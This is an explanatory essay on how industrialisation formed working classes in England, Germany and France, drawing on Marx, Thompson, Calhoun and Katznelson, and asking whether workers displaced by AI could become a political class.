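# How industrialisation made a working class, and whether AI could make a class of displaced people

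## What does it mean for a class to form?

A social class is a large group of people who hold a similar position in an economy, such as landowners, factory workers or small farmers. Class formation is the process by which such people come to live, think and act as a group. The best-known case is the working class of the nineteenth century. Industrialisation drew craftsmen, farm labourers and their children into mines, mills and factories, and over several generations they built their own trade unions, newspapers and political parties. Historians and sociologists still argue about how this happened and whether it was inevitable.

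The argument has a new use because some people in the technology industry expect artificial intelligence (AI) to leave much of the population without paid work. A displaced worker is someone who has lost a job or trade to a machine or program, whether or not they find other work. If displaced workers became numerous and stayed out of work, they might form a displaced class, a lasting group of people without paid work who share an identity and act together in politics. They might instead remain millions of separate people with the same problem. Telling these outcomes apart requires a fairly exact definition of class, but people use the word to mean several different things.

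In *Alternative Foundations of Class Analysis*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2002) separates four questions that "class" may answer: how people rank themselves, why some have better prospects than others, which economic divisions lead to open conflict, and which struggles could transform capitalism altogether. His example is the response to a new seven-class scheme for the British census, which the BBC reported in March 2001. Listeners went online to look up their class. A police inspector placed in Class I with doctors, lawyers and chief executives said he did not see himself as socially or economically in the same class as them. A truck driver objected to Class VII because his job took skill. The scheme's designer explained that it measured the security and terms of employment, which were poor for truck drivers. Much of the disagreement over whether class is dying comes from confusing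 the four questions. People may stop voting or identifying by class while their prospects still depend on property and jobs.

### From sharing a position to acting on it

Most later writers start from a distinction that Karl Marx drew in *The Poverty of Philosophy* in 1847. Marx argued that workers are already a class in relation to capital because they share a situation and interests, but that they become a class "for itself" through struggle. In his account, large-scale industry gathers a crowd of strangers in one place. They compete for work, but they all want to keep wages up, so they combine against the employer. Employers combine in return, and the workers come to need their association more than the wages it was meant to protect. Marx noted with relish that English economists were amazed to see workers give up a good part of their pay to keep it going. At that point the association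 turns political.

French peasants of the same period did not fully become a class. Marx, in passages gathered as *Excerpts on Social Classes & Class Conflict*, describes millions of families on small farms who lived in similar conditions but had almost no dealings with each other. Each family grew most of its own food, and the roads were bad. He compares the peasantry to a sack of potatoes because it was only a sum of similar families. The peasants were a class in the sense that their way of life set them against other classes, but not in the fuller sense, because they had no national bond or political organisation. Marx concluded that they could not represent themselves and would look for a master to do it, and they found one in Louis Bonaparte.

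Nearly every step in Marx's account of how workers became a class happens at work or concerns wages. People without jobs have no factory to crowd them together and no common employer to resist, so they seem more likely to remain separate, like the potatoes in Marx's sack, unless something else unites them. A common source of income would probably not be enough. In a chapter of *Capital*, Marx considered whether living on wages, profit or rent is what makes a class, and objected that by this standard doctors and officials would be classes too. The manuscript breaks off before he gives an answer. The same objection applies to people who live on transfers, meaning income that the state or another body pays without work in return, such as pensions, grants or a basic income.

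Marx expected the workers' struggle to end in revolution, but in the West it mostly did not. Somers (2009), in *Class formation and capitalism*, describes the decades of research on class formation that followed as the study of an absence, in which scholars kept asking why Western workers lacked the revolutionary outlook Marx had predicted.

The English historian E. P. Thompson had attacked the assumption behind that question, which is that the working class is a thing, a number of people who stand in a certain relation to the means of production. In the preface to *The Making of the English Working Class*, Thompson (1963) wrote that anyone who assumes this can work out what outlook the class ought to have, and when the actual people turn out not to have it, a party or a theorist can supply it on their behalf. Thompson thought of class as something that happens between people when some of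 them, through experiences they share or inherit, come to feel and express common interests among themselves and against others. In his account, there is only a multitude of individuals at any single moment, but patterns appear in their relationships, ideas and institutions over decades (from 1780 to 1832 in his history of England). Working life largely determines people's experience, on this view, but not what they make of it, so similar groups in different countries can end up thinking quite differently.

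If class exists only where people feel it, nobody can say that a group has common interests it has failed to notice, though people often want to say this. *A Flawed Conception of Class*, a critique of Thompson's preface, faults him for denying that a class can exist whether or not people recognise it. The sociologist Craig Calhoun has a more practical reservation about scale. Neighbours who know one another can riot or march together, but Calhoun would not call that class struggle. A class consists mostly of people who never meet, so they need good transport and communications to act together. These were not good enough until industrialisation had gone beyond its level in the early 1830s. Marx made a similar point when he credited the railways with letting workers achieve in a few years a union that had taken medieval townsmen centuries.

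The Swedish sociologist Göran Therborn treats class formation as two parallel processes, one economic and one political. In the economic process, people move into new kinds of work, the work shapes them, and a mass labour force appears. In the political process, those people develop a common identity and begin to act together towards other classes. Therborn differs from Thompson mainly over power. He argues that what a class can achieve depends partly on how strongly its members feel they belong to it, but also on their position in the economy and the organisation and resources they can call on. A group could therefore be intensely aware of itself and still achieve little. In Therborn's account, class formation never finishes. Later generations inherit habits of action from the class's founding period, and the class can still break up or change form.

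### Four levels, and the coal miners

The American political scientist Ira Katznelson distinguishes four levels of class formation: economic position, ways of life, shared outlook and collective action. He sets them out in his introduction to *Working-Class Formation* (Katznelson and Zolberg, 2021), a collection first published in 1986 on how class, and not some other bond, became central to the thinking and action of working people in France, Germany and the United States. He treats each level as a separate question to put to the evidence. Reaching one level does not guarantee reaching the next, and whether a group goes further depends on circumstances that could have been different.

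British coal miners around 1900 had reached all four. Their economic position was clear. Roughly three-quarters of a million people worked in the industry. A hewer, who cut coal at the face, owned little besides his tools and lived on what the company paid him for each ton he sent up.

The location of coal shaped how miners lived. Rows of houses went up beside the shaft, often well away from any town, and the coal company was often the landlord. Neighbours worked the same shifts, sons followed fathers underground, and families met at the same chapel, club and co-operative shop. The people killed in a pit explosion came from the same few streets.

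A shared outlook grew out of this, a sense of "us" that set miners against owners. Piecework helped. Because pay depended on weight, men constantly suspected the company of cheating at the scales, and from 1860 the law let them appoint one of their own, a checkweighman, to watch the weighing. Every tub of coal was now checked by one man for the company and another for the miners, so the miners saw every day the conflict of interests that Marx described.

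Miners acted collectively through unions and votes. Several county unions joined in 1889 to form the Miners' Federation of Great Britain. The reform of 1884 had given the vote to most male householders in county districts, and because miners lived close together, they could outvote everyone else in some constituencies and send their own officials to Parliament. Most of the miners' MPs sat with the Liberals until the federation joined the Labour Party in 1909, so the miners had a powerful national union for about twenty years before they had a separate party.

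Other groups stopped at an earlier stage. More than a million women and girls in Britain worked as domestic servants around 1900, and they depended on wages as completely as coal miners did. But they lived one or two to a household under the employer's roof, with no equivalent of the pit village, so they shared an economic position without a common way of life. In the Lanarkshire coalfield in Scotland, Protestant and Irish Catholic miners worked the same seams and lived in the same kind of village, yet for much of the nineteenth century many of them saw one another as rivals. Their common way of life did not bring a shared outlook. A group can also keep a shared outlook after losing the means to act on it. The miners of Northumberland and Durham struck for months in 1844. The owners evicted families from company houses, brought in replacements and broke the union, and Durham had no lasting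 county union again until 1869. The men of Durham probably still had a sense of "us" during those twenty-five years, but they lacked an organisation.

A group can also lose a level of class formation it once reached. Hechter uses the term "class politics" only for what a class for itself does, whether voting or something more demanding. He finds that such politics has largely receded, although most adults in rich countries still live on wages.

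### Names for people without work

Unlike the miners, who called themselves miners, people outside regular paid work have mostly been named by others. Each of these names implies a theory about what such people are and what they will do.

Marx used the term "reserve army of labour" for unemployed people whose availability holds down the wages of those in work. His collaborator Friedrich Engels had used the image in 1845, and Marx explained how the process worked in *Capital* in 1867. In slack times, workers are wary of asking for more pay because the unemployed could replace them. In a boom, employers hire from among the unemployed, so wages rise less than they otherwise would. In this theory, the unemployed are still part of the labour market because employers need them in reserve. That may no longer be true if technology becomes good enough to make people unnecessary even in a boom.

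Marx and Engels used "lumpenproletariat", from a German word for rags, as a dismissive term for poor people outside regular work, whom they thought unable to organise. Marx included beggars, pickpockets, discharged soldiers and ragpickers, and expected them to sell their services to reactionary politicians. The term is close to useless as a description of who was poor and why, but it has lasted because it came with a prediction that people without a place in production will follow whoever pays them.

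The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal brought the word "underclass" into American debate in 1963 to describe people whom economic change had pushed into lasting unemployment, and who were drifting further from the rest of the nation. By the 1980s its meaning had changed. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* quotes the economist Isabel Sawhill, whose 1989 list of its hallmarks was mostly about conduct: violent crime, drug abuse, teenage pregnancy, illiteracy and joblessness. The useful core of the idea, which does not depend on either diagnosis, is a group shut out of regular work for so long that its position passes from one generation to the next.

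The British economist Guy Standing popularised "precariat", a blend of "precarious" and "proletariat", in a 2011 book. It covers people who go from one insecure job to another without a stable occupation or the benefits that used to come with one. Most of them have paid work, so they overlap only partly with the displaced. Standing described the precariat as a class in the making, which in Marx's terms means it is not yet a class for itself. In the mid-2010s, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari went much further with the "useless class", people who are unemployable because machines do everything they could offer, and do it better. Harari later added that irrelevance is harder to fight than exploitation, since exploited workers can at least refuse to work for a day.

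Since 2025 people in Silicon Valley have talked of a "permanent underclass". The journalist Jasmine Sun describes this as a forecast that people have a short time left to build wealth before machines replace human labour, after which everyone stays in the class they are in. Sun reports in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026) that most economists and AI experts do not expect this. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, she called the phrase in many ways a meme and a hyperbole, but said it changes behaviour. People in their twenties, she said, explain that they have to take a certain job to escape the permanent underclass.

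That is an odd way to use the name of a class. Miners in pit villages didn't join the union to escape being miners, but the young engineers use the phrase for a fate that each tries to avoid alone, which sets them competing with each other. Sun also noticed some movement the other way. Layoffs had made well-paid software engineers see that they were workers a boss could dismiss, and one of the most common replies to the essay on Instagram was that America already had an underclass and that "we're all" in it.

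### What a displaced class would need

If people displaced by AI were to become a class as the miners did, five things would have to be true of them.

1. They would share an economic position, close enough to give them the same interests. Having no job may not suffice, if one person lives on savings and the next on a disability payment.
2. Their membership would last. The sociologist John Scott, in a discussion of class today, separates economic classes from social classes, which, as Scott (2002) explains, form through association and through how easily people move in and out. People who expect to be back at work by spring have little reason to build anything together.
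3. They would have a common identity, and would think of themselves as "us" at least some of the time, ahead of religion, region or former profession.
4. They would have organisation: unions, parties, mutual aid societies or some new equivalent that can take decisions and keep going after a defeat.
5. They would have some source of power, a way to make others give them what they want.

Shared position, common identity and organisation correspond roughly to Katznelson's economic position, shared outlook and collective action. Lasting membership is a criterion because a common way of life takes years to develop, and because the miners could take such membership for granted but the unemployed cannot. The requirement that a class have power comes from Therborn and is the easiest to dispute. By Thompson's definition, a powerless group that feels and voices its common interests is already a class,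 and denying it the name because it loses is somewhat harsh. But the question about AI is largely political, and in politics the difference between a class that can win something and one that cannot is too important to leave out.

The miners' own power came partly from organisation, which is called associational power, and partly from their place in production, which is called structural power. Structural power is mainly the power to stop production by striking. When the miners struck, furnaces went out and trains stopped running. People without jobs have no work to withhold, so any power they had would have to come from organisation, votes or some other kind of disruption.

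## How did English workers become a working class?

In 1790 England had tailors, weavers, miners, shoemakers and farm labourers, but few of them thought of one another as members of the same class. Tailors were loyal to their trade and labourers to their parish. Half a century later, more than three million people in Britain signed a single petition for working men's right to vote. Machinery was only part of the reason for this change, because governments also pushed very different workers together by refusing them all the same things, including the vote.

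### From the commons to Peterloo

The change in economic position began on the land. Many eighteenth-century villagers could graze a cow or gather fuel on common land, so wages were only part of their living. Between 1760 and 1820, landowners in village after village enclosed the commons, dividing them into private holdings. Thompson describes the labourer after enclosure as landless and, in the south, often dependent on poor relief. In trades carried on at home, small masters were giving way to larger employers, so most weavers, stocking-makers and nail-makers came to work for wages. Great Britain's population grew from 10.5 million in 1801 to 18.1 million in 1841. More and more people therefore shared an economic position, the first of Katznelson's levels, but they had no common organisation.

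Artisans built the first political organisation of English workers. In January 1792 the shoemaker Thomas Hardy and a few friends founded the London Corresponding Society to campaign for votes for all men. Members paid a penny a week, and the society exchanged letters with similar groups elsewhere. One of its first rules set no limit on the number of members, a departure at a time when people with property controlled politics. The society probably never had more than a few thousand active members in London, and similar societies survived precariously in about twenty towns. But Britain went to war with revolutionary France in 1793, and ministers took the societies seriously. The government tried Hardy for treason in 1794, but a jury acquitted him. Parliament banned the society by name in 1799.

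In the same year Parliament passed the first of two Combination Acts, which made it a crime for workers to combine for higher wages or shorter hours. Thompson sees the acts as a bargain between landowners, who wanted to put down political conspiracies, and manufacturers, who wanted to stop workers conspiring to raise wages. Weavers who wanted the vote now had the same opponents as those who wanted higher pay. Manufacturers also got rid of old laws that had regulated apprenticeship and pay.

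By 1818, some workers saw employers and workers as two distinct classes. A writer who signed as "A Journeyman Cotton Spinner" described them that way in an address to the public during a strike in Manchester that year. The spinner also complained that the masters had a combination of their own, started at Stockport in 1802, whose members would not hire a spinner until they had checked that his last master had discharged him. A man who left over wages therefore could not get work at any other large mill nearby. Most of the magistrates who could hear his dispute had come from the same trade as the masters. Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824. Strikes followed, and an act of 1825 kept unions legal but confined them to bargaining over wages and hours, and penalised vaguely defined "molestation".

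On 16 August 1819 about 60,000 people gathered at St Peter's Field in Manchester to call for parliamentary reform. Many had marched in from the weaving villages with bands and banners. Magistrates sent mounted yeomanry, a part-time force that included local manufacturers and shopkeepers, to help arrest the main speaker, and then regular cavalry to clear the field. The horsemen killed about eighteen people and injured more than six hundred. The name Peterloo, a bitter play on Waterloo, gave reformers across the country a shared memory of the state and armed employers acting together. The government thanked the magistrates, then restricted public meetings and extended the newspaper tax to cheap political papers.

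### The Reform Act and the Poor Law

Middle-class and working-class reformers campaigned together between 1830 and 1832, and the crowds that frightened Parliament were largely working-class. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote in towns to men who occupied property worth £10 a year, which included manufacturers and most shopkeepers but excluded nearly all workers. About one man in five in England and Wales could now vote. In Preston, where almost any resident man had been able to vote, the act let existing voters keep that right but allowed nobody new to gain it.

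Roberts (2025), in *Chartism*, describes the resentment that followed. Many workers felt that the middle classes had used them for political pressure and then discarded them. Before 1832, the people without votes had included some of the richest manufacturers in Manchester. The act made the division between voters and non-voters fairly close to the one between employers and workers. A shoemaker and a coal miner had little in common at work, but the law now denied them both the vote for the same reason.

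The new Parliament soon showed workers how exclusion from the vote could hurt them. Under the old Poor Law, parishes had often topped up low wages or supported unemployed people in their own homes. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 aimed to end this for anyone fit to work, offering them help only inside a workhouse. Conditions there had to be worse than those of the poorest independent labourer, and officials separated husbands from wives. Practice varied, and many northern towns resisted, but almost everyone who lived on wages faced the threat, since a slump or an injury could leave them with nowhere else to turn.

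### The institutions that held people together

Between these crises, workers met and pooled their money in institutions of their own, the largest of which were the friendly societies. Members paid in a few pence a week and drew on the fund when they were ill or had a funeral to pay for. An official return of 1803 recorded nearly 10,000 societies in England and Wales, with about 700,000 members. The societies were legal, so some unions used them as cover while the Combination Acts were in force. Many people also learned from them how to keep minutes, elect officers and manage shared money.

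Unions were weaker than their reputation suggests. The cotton spinners formed a national union in 1829, the builders followed in 1831, and from 1833 the Grand National Consolidated Trades Union tried to unite all trades. According to Calhoun's *Class, place and industrial revolution*, all of them still depended on close-knit local groups and dominant personalities. The Grand National's supporters claimed at least half a million members, but only about 16,000 seem to have paid dues. In 1834 a court sentenced six farm labourers from Tolpuddle in Dorset to transportation to Australia for swearing a secret union oath, and the Grand National collapsed soon afterwards.

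Newspapers reached further. A tax of fourpence a copy made legal papers too expensive for most workers, so radical printers didn't pay it, and the courts jailed hundreds of people for selling untaxed papers. Henry Hetherington's *Poor Man's Guardian*, which cost a penny, sold perhaps 15,000 copies a week at its height in the early 1830s. The historian Peter Gurney's 2025 lecture *The Chartist Revolution* cites a contemporary estimate of 25,000 a week for Hetherington's next paper, the *London Dispatch*. The *Northern Star*, a Leeds paper that paid the reduced tax, averaged about 36,000 in 1839. People read these papers aloud in pubs and workshops, so the audience was larger than the sales figures. A weaver in Carlisle could learn within days what shoemakers in Northampton had resolved, and could see that they had the same complaint.

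Thompson thought that Methodism had drilled workers in obedience, but radicals borrowed its methods, including the "class", a small group that met weekly under a leader and collected subscriptions. Some workers opened their own chapels. The "Democratic Chapel" at Arnold, near Nottingham, had a Sunday school, a library, a benefit society and a co-operative store. Gurney found twenty institutions in the *Northern Star* that called themselves "Democratic", from coffee houses to debating societies, and thinks there were more.

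Co-operative stores bought food wholesale and shared the profits among their customers. Several hundred existed by the early 1830s, but most failed. The store that weavers and other workers opened at Rochdale in 1844 began with 28 members and had about 600 by 1850. Its membership was tiny compared with that of the friendly societies, but the store lasted. People who belonged to a benefit club, read the *Star* and shopped at the co-op had begun to share a way of life, the second of Katznelson's levels, even if they worked in different trades.

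### Chartism and its three petitions

Chartism brought these people together. It took its name from the People's Charter, which London radicals published in 1838. The Charter's six points were votes for all men over 21, a secret ballot, constituencies of equal size, annual elections, pay for MPs, and no property requirement for becoming one. Supporters petitioned Parliament for it in 1839, 1842 and 1848.

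Few Chartist petitioners expected Parliament to agree. Chase (2019), in *What Did Chartism Petition For?*, quotes a Preston handloom weaver who wrote in 1839 that no worker who signed had thought for a moment that the legislature would grant the Charter. But petitioning was an undoubted legal right, so it gave people a lawful reason to hold mass meetings and organisers a reason to knock on doors. In Tavistock, Devon, organisers walked the whole town and collected 1,366 signatures, about 22% of the inhabitants, in a borough that had 247 electors in 1832. In Sheerness, a dockyard town that Chartism had not reached before, two men collected 800 names in four evenings after work.

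The first petition for the Charter had 1,280,000 signatures, and the Commons refused by 235 votes to 46 to consider it, as UK Parliament's *1839 Chartist Petition* records. In November 1839 several thousand armed Chartists marched on Newport in south Wales, and soldiers killed about twenty of them. A petition to pardon the march's leaders drew even more signatures than the first.

The second petition for the Charter, in 1842, was the high point of Chartism. History of Parliament's *The 1842 Chartist Petition* (2018) gives the number of signatures as 3,315,752, equal to about a third of all adults in Britain. Building workers carried the roll, which weighed about 300 kilograms, through London. It would not fit through the door of the Commons, so they took it apart and heaped the sheets on the floor. MPs rejected the petition by 287 votes to 49.

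The number of signatures is an imprecise measure of support, because canvassers welcomed women's and children's names and signing took only a moment. The National Charter Association, the movement's main organisation, had about 50,000 members in some 400 branches, or roughly one member for every 66 people who signed. Still, it is hard to think of another cause for which a third of the adult population had signed anything.

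The third petition badly damaged the movement. Feargus O'Connor, the best-known Chartist leader and by then an MP, told the Commons in April 1848 that it had 5,706,000 signatures. A committee had them counted and reported 1,975,496. The Peel Web's *The parliamentary debate on the Third Chartist Petition* lists "Victoria Rex", the Duke of Wellington, "Pug Nose", "Flat Nose" and "No Cheese" among the names. The committee also found many consecutive sheets in the same handwriting.

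O'Connor's figure of 5.7 million was almost certainly wrong. If 3.3 million was a third of the adult population in 1842, 5.7 million would have been more than half of it six years later. But the official count was also open to question. O'Connor objected that thirteen clerks could not have counted so many names in seventeen hours, and the arithmetic partly supports him. Each clerk would have had to count about 8,900 signatures an hour, or five every two seconds, which is possible when counting full sheets but not when examining names. Signatures in the same handwriting are also weak evidence of fraud, because many supporters could not write and had others sign for them. Chase concludes that critics almost certainly exaggerated the petition's faults. Even two million genuine signatures would have been an enormous number, but that total looked humiliating after O'Connor's claim.

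Mass Chartism did not recover. In 1849 only nineteen places sent petitions, with 53,816 signatures in total, and in 1852 the total was 11,834. The last national convention met in 1858.

### Did workers make themselves a class?

Friedrich Engels thought factories had created the working class. In 1845 he described factory hands as the eldest children of the industrial revolution and the core of the labour movement. Thompson replied that factory hands were late arrivals. In 1833 the United Kingdom's textile mills employed about 192,000 adults in total, fewer than the number of handloom weavers in cotton alone. In many towns the labour movement got its ideas and leaders from shoemakers, saddlers, printers, booksellers and building workers.

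These people already had beliefs about what was fair. They had inherited an idea of equality before the law, memories of village rights, and customs about how a trade should treat its members. Many knew the work of Thomas Paine, whose *Rights of Man* had attacked monarchy and hereditary privilege in 1791. When a master skimped on apprenticeship or paid in goods from his own shop, they could say which right he had violated. Some of the bitterest disputes of the early 1830s were less about wages than about payment in goods, factory hours and the right to join a union. This is what Thompson meant when he wrote that "the working class made itself as much as it was made."

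Thompson's argument depends partly on a counterfactual. In 1792 manufacturers and professional men were still prominent in the campaign for reform, and Thompson thinks they were close to winning at least part of it. Had they won, working people would have followed a middle-class movement. Instead, the French Revolution scared the manufacturers into an alliance with the landowners, and artisans had to carry on alone, with their own leaders and their own press. We can't test what would have happened otherwise. But when middle-class leaders returned in 1830, a great many workers followed them, which suggests Thompson was right that it could easily have gone the other way.

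He has weaker evidence for his claim that by 1832 most English working people felt a common interest against their rulers and employers. This evidence includes radical papers, pamphlets and informers' reports to the Home Office, which preserve the words of people who wrote things down or alarmed a magistrate. They reveal much less about, say, a Norfolk ploughman who did neither.

### Neighbours or a national class?

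Calhoun accepts that the protests happened but doubts that a class was behind them. As McNall (1986) summarises his case in *Class Analysis and Social Movement Theory*, the radicalism that Thompson credits to the working class came from communities of artisans, who fought together because they already had strong ties to one another. They could be very radical because they were defending a whole way of life. But their ties were local, while capital and government were organised nationally.

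The transport and post that Calhoun thinks a national class needs developed slowly. The journey from London to Edinburgh took ten to twelve days in the 1750s and still took nearly two in 1836. The first railway between Liverpool and Manchester opened in 1830, but trains remained a luxury for most workers until well after mid-century. By 1871 the railways were selling about 200 million third-class tickets a year. Cheap uniform postage began in 1840. Lasting national unions emerged over the same period, starting with the engineers in 1851.

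The Chartists are the obvious counterexample to Calhoun's objection. They organised in almost a thousand places in 1839 and gathered 3.3 million signatures in 1842, using stagecoaches, the new penny post and a weekly newspaper. Calhoun treats Chartism as a transitional case, and its later history supports him, because the Chartists could mobilise people across the country for a few months but could not keep a national organisation strong after a defeat. His objection is therefore stronger against the claim that a durable class existed by 1832 than against the claim that people in distant towns had come to see themselves as members of one class.

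Calhoun also explains that the later unions survived because they had regular contributions from people with fairly stable jobs in the occupations that industry was expanding. The trades that industry kept undermining had produced much of the earlier protest, but they could not pay for permanent officials. Members of a displaced class would by definition come from threatened jobs, so they might lack steady subscriptions too, even though they would have much better communications than the Chartists.

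### A class, or everyone without a vote?

The historian Gareth Stedman Jones made a different objection, that historians had not listened to what Chartists said. His *Rethinking Chartism* (1983) starts from the radical MP Thomas Duncombe's explanation in 1842 that the people once called radicals, and then reformers, were now called Chartists. Chartists blamed poverty on a corrupt political system in which the propertied made the laws, raised the taxes and lived off the proceeds. Employers mattered in this account mainly because they had the vote. The basic division, in words that Roberts quotes, was "between the represented and the unrepresented". Any excluded group could have used this language, and middle-class radicals had used it before 1832. The language also helps to explain why Chartism faded, because the belief that a selfish Parliament caused people's misery became harder to hold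 in the 1840s, when Parliament limited working hours and repealed the tax on imported corn.

Chase replies that this reading relies too heavily on the movement's first year. The Birmingham Political Union, which had middle-class leaders, wrote the 1839 petition. It counted masters among the people and asked that their capital get its due reward. Two Chartist leaders wrote the 1842 petition, complaining of starvation wages, long factory hours and monopolies of land and machinery. The 1842 and 1848 petitions both use the vocabulary of class. Chase has a point, but the favourite phrase was "class legislation", which is still a complaint about who makes the laws.

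Gurney (2025), in *Rethinking the Language of Chartism*, tested the question by counting words in the *Northern Star* from 1838 to 1850. Appeals to the British constitution became rarer, while "democracy", "democratic" and "democrat" became more common, which he takes as a sign of the movement's independent class character. The count shows that Chartists moved away from the older radical language, but it is only indirect evidence about class because it does not cover words about employers or wages.

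Roberts thinks the political and economic readings are compatible, and this seems the best answer. Chartists told workers that they would stay poor as long as the propertied controlled Parliament. Without that explanation, a hungry person has little reason to demand annual elections. It was easy to believe in 1839 because, since 1832, workers and people without a vote had been almost the same group.

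### The women in the movement

Women did much of the work of the industrial revolution, but this history has often left them out. Thompson noted that domestic servants, most of whom were women, were the largest group of working people after farm workers. But he looked closely at only three groups, field labourers, artisans and weavers, because he thought their experience did most to shape the outlook of the class. The American historian Joan Scott objected to this kind of reasoning. In a 1988 essay, she argued that Thompson's story includes women but treats class itself as masculine, with the skilled man and his rational politics as its model. The historian Anna Clark later showed how often male artisans had defended their trades by keeping women out, and how Chartists came to argue that a man's wage should be enough to keep his wife at home.

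A good deal of evidence supports them. When the framework knitters of the Midlands petitioned Parliament in 1812, their leaders allowed all the men in the trade to sign but none of the women. The Reform Act was the first to specify that voters had to be male, and the Charter would have kept that rule. Women also had their own grievances about machinery. The Manchester spinner of 1818 recalled that spinners' wives used to earn eight to twelve shillings a week by cleaning raw cotton at home, until a steam-driven machine took over the work and they had to take a mill job at about half the pay or earn nothing.

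Even so, early Chartism depended on women. In the places that counted their signatures separately in 1839, women usually supplied between 13 and 20 per cent of the total, and in the Fife textile village of Falkland they supplied half. Mary Pares, a blacksmith's wife with six children, collected hundreds of names in Greenwich for the 1842 petition. By 1848 women's share had fallen to about 8 per cent. Chase, following the historian Dorothy Thompson, links the decline to the movement's shift from open-air gatherings of whole communities to indoor meetings with rules and subscriptions. This shift made organisations last longer, as Calhoun would expect, but it also limited them to people with a regular wage and free evenings, most of whom were men.

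### How long it took, and what it means for people who can vote

If Thompson is right, the English working class took about fifty years to form, from the 1780s to 1832. On Calhoun's stricter test, which requires lasting national organisations, it did not form until the 1880s, nearly a century after Hardy's first meeting. Hardy died in October 1832, four months after the Reform Act became law, so by Thompson's dating he lived just long enough to see the class he had helped to form.

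For most of that time, exclusion from the vote united workers in a way that the economy alone could not have. It gave people in hundreds of different trades the same grievance and the same demand, and it kept richer reformers from absorbing them after 1832. People whom AI displaces in a democracy will have the advantage of already having the vote, which the Chartists never won. But no law will set them apart from everyone else, and existing parties will compete for their votes individually. A former accountant and a former lorry driver may have voted for opposing parties all their lives, and losing their jobs would not by itself give them a reason to stop.

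People displaced by AI might still be united by some other rule that treats them all alike. The Poor Law of 1834 united people who could lose their wages at any time, and a harsh benefits system might do the same. But this bond would be weaker than the Chartists' shared lack of the vote, because a government that needs the votes of the people it offends can change the rule before they build a lasting opposition.

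## Why did class politics differ between Germany, France and the United States?

English workers came to see themselves as a class partly because the law denied them the vote. Other countries industrialised under different political rules, and their workers developed very different politics. About 35 per cent of German voters chose the Social Democratic Party in 1912. French socialists won about 17 per cent in 1914, and the American socialist Eugene Debs won 6 per cent in the presidential election of 1912. In Britain, the Labour Party won about 7 per cent in January 1910, although it contested only 78 seats. Britain had industrialised first, so if factories alone determined what kind of class formed, its socialist vote should have been the largest of the four.

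Katznelson and Zolberg designed their collection to explain such differences. In his *Book review* of the collection, Calhoun (1988) notes that nearly all the chapters reject the idea that economic development comes close to explaining class formation. Zolberg concludes that politics mattered most, particularly whether a new working class faced an absolutist state or a liberal one.

### Germany: a vote that could not change the government

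Germany industrialised late and fast. Essen, where Krupp made steel, grew from about 50,000 people in 1871 to nearly 300,000 in 1910. Ferdinand Lassalle founded the first German workers' party in 1863, before most of this growth, when many workers were still journeymen whose main loyalty was to their trade. The party helped to build the German unions, whereas in Britain the unions came decades before the Labour Party.

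From 1871 all German men over 25 could vote for the national parliament, the Reichstag. England's experience suggests that this should have weakened class politics, but the vote gave German men little power because the emperor chose the chancellor and the Reichstag could not dismiss him. Prussia, where about three-fifths of Germans lived, gave more weight to the votes of men who paid more tax when electing its own parliament. In 1908 the Social Democrats won nearly a quarter of the Prussian vote but only seven of the 443 seats.

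The state also treated socialists as enemies. In 1878 two men tried to kill the emperor, and the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, blamed the socialist party, which had not been involved. The Reichstag then passed an anti-socialist law and kept renewing it until 1890. Police could close socialist associations, newspapers and meetings, and expel organisers from their home towns. Courts jailed about 1,500 people. But socialists could still stand for the Reichstag as individuals, so the party survived by campaigning in elections. Members met as singing clubs and smuggled their newspaper in from Zurich. The socialist vote fell from 493,000 in 1877 to 312,000 in 1881, then rose to 1.4 million in 1890, more than any other party received. Repression doesn't explain all of this growth, because the industrial workforce was growing too, but it clearly failed to stop the party.

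Once the law lapsed, Social Democrats built what historians call a milieu, a set of institutions that could fill most of a member's free time. By 1914 the party had more than a million members and about 90 newspapers. Its supporters had their own choirs, gymnastics clubs, cycling clubs and lending libraries, and the party ran a school in Berlin where the revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg taught economics. In Calhoun's reading, no other working class in the collection shared a class identity as widely or mobilised as many people on the basis of class.

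According to the historian Mary Nolan's chapter, many German miners, women and permanently unskilled workers remained hostile to social democracy. The miners' hostility is surprising, since British miners readily formed a class, but many miners in the Ruhr were Catholics or Poles. In the 1870s Bismarck had also attacked the Catholic Church, jailing priests and bishops, and Catholic workers had rallied to a Catholic party. The Ruhr therefore had separate socialist, Christian and Polish miners' unions. When the socialist and Polish unions struck in 1912, the Christian union refused to join them, and the strike collapsed. State pressure seems to have strengthened class identity among socialists and religious identity among Catholics.

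The party also gained less from its size than one might expect. According to Nolan, it could not use its votes constructively in an unreformed parliament and became fatalistic as a result.

### France: socialism from small workshops

French workers were famous for their radicalism long before most of them worked in factories. A survey of Paris in 1847 and 1848 counted about 65,000 employers and 343,000 workers, and half of the employers worked alone or with a single employee. Older historians found it paradoxical that French workers were more class-conscious than British workers, even though Britain was more industrialised.

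The American historian William Sewell explains the paradox through the language of the trades. Before the French Revolution, each skilled trade in a town was usually a legal body, with a patron saint and rules about training and quality. The revolutionaries abolished these bodies in 1791 and banned workers and masters from forming associations, believing that a free nation consists of individual citizens. Artisans still kept their brotherhoods and mutual aid societies.

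In July 1830 Parisian artisans helped overthrow the king. They then asked the new government to regulate wages and restrict machines, and it replied that this would violate the liberty of industry. Sewell argues that they responded by expressing the old solidarity of their trades in the language of the 1789 Revolution. They reasoned that since citizens were free to associate, a trade could be an association of free citizens, and that workers were the heart of the sovereign people because their labour produced the nation's wealth. In his account, these ideas led easily to an association of all trades, which amounted to a class, and to workshops owned by the associated workers, a form of socialism. After the revolution of February 1848, delegates elected by the trades met in the Luxembourg Palace and sat in the seats of the old House of Peers.

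Capitalism still matters in this account, and Calhoun stresses Sewell's point that it transformed France too, though in a different way from Britain. For instance, merchants who sold ready-made clothes split a tailor's work into simpler tasks and gave them to lower-paid workers in their own homes. Tailors could lose their independence this way without the introduction of steam power.

The philosopher Jacques Rancière argued in 1983 that historians had overstated the importance of craft pride. Many militants were tailors or shoemakers, whose trades had low prestige, and some of the workers who wrote most eloquently about labour wanted to escape it. This weakens the idea that artisans became socialists because they loved their craft. It weakens Sewell's claim about language less, since people can use the vocabulary of a trade without enjoying the work.

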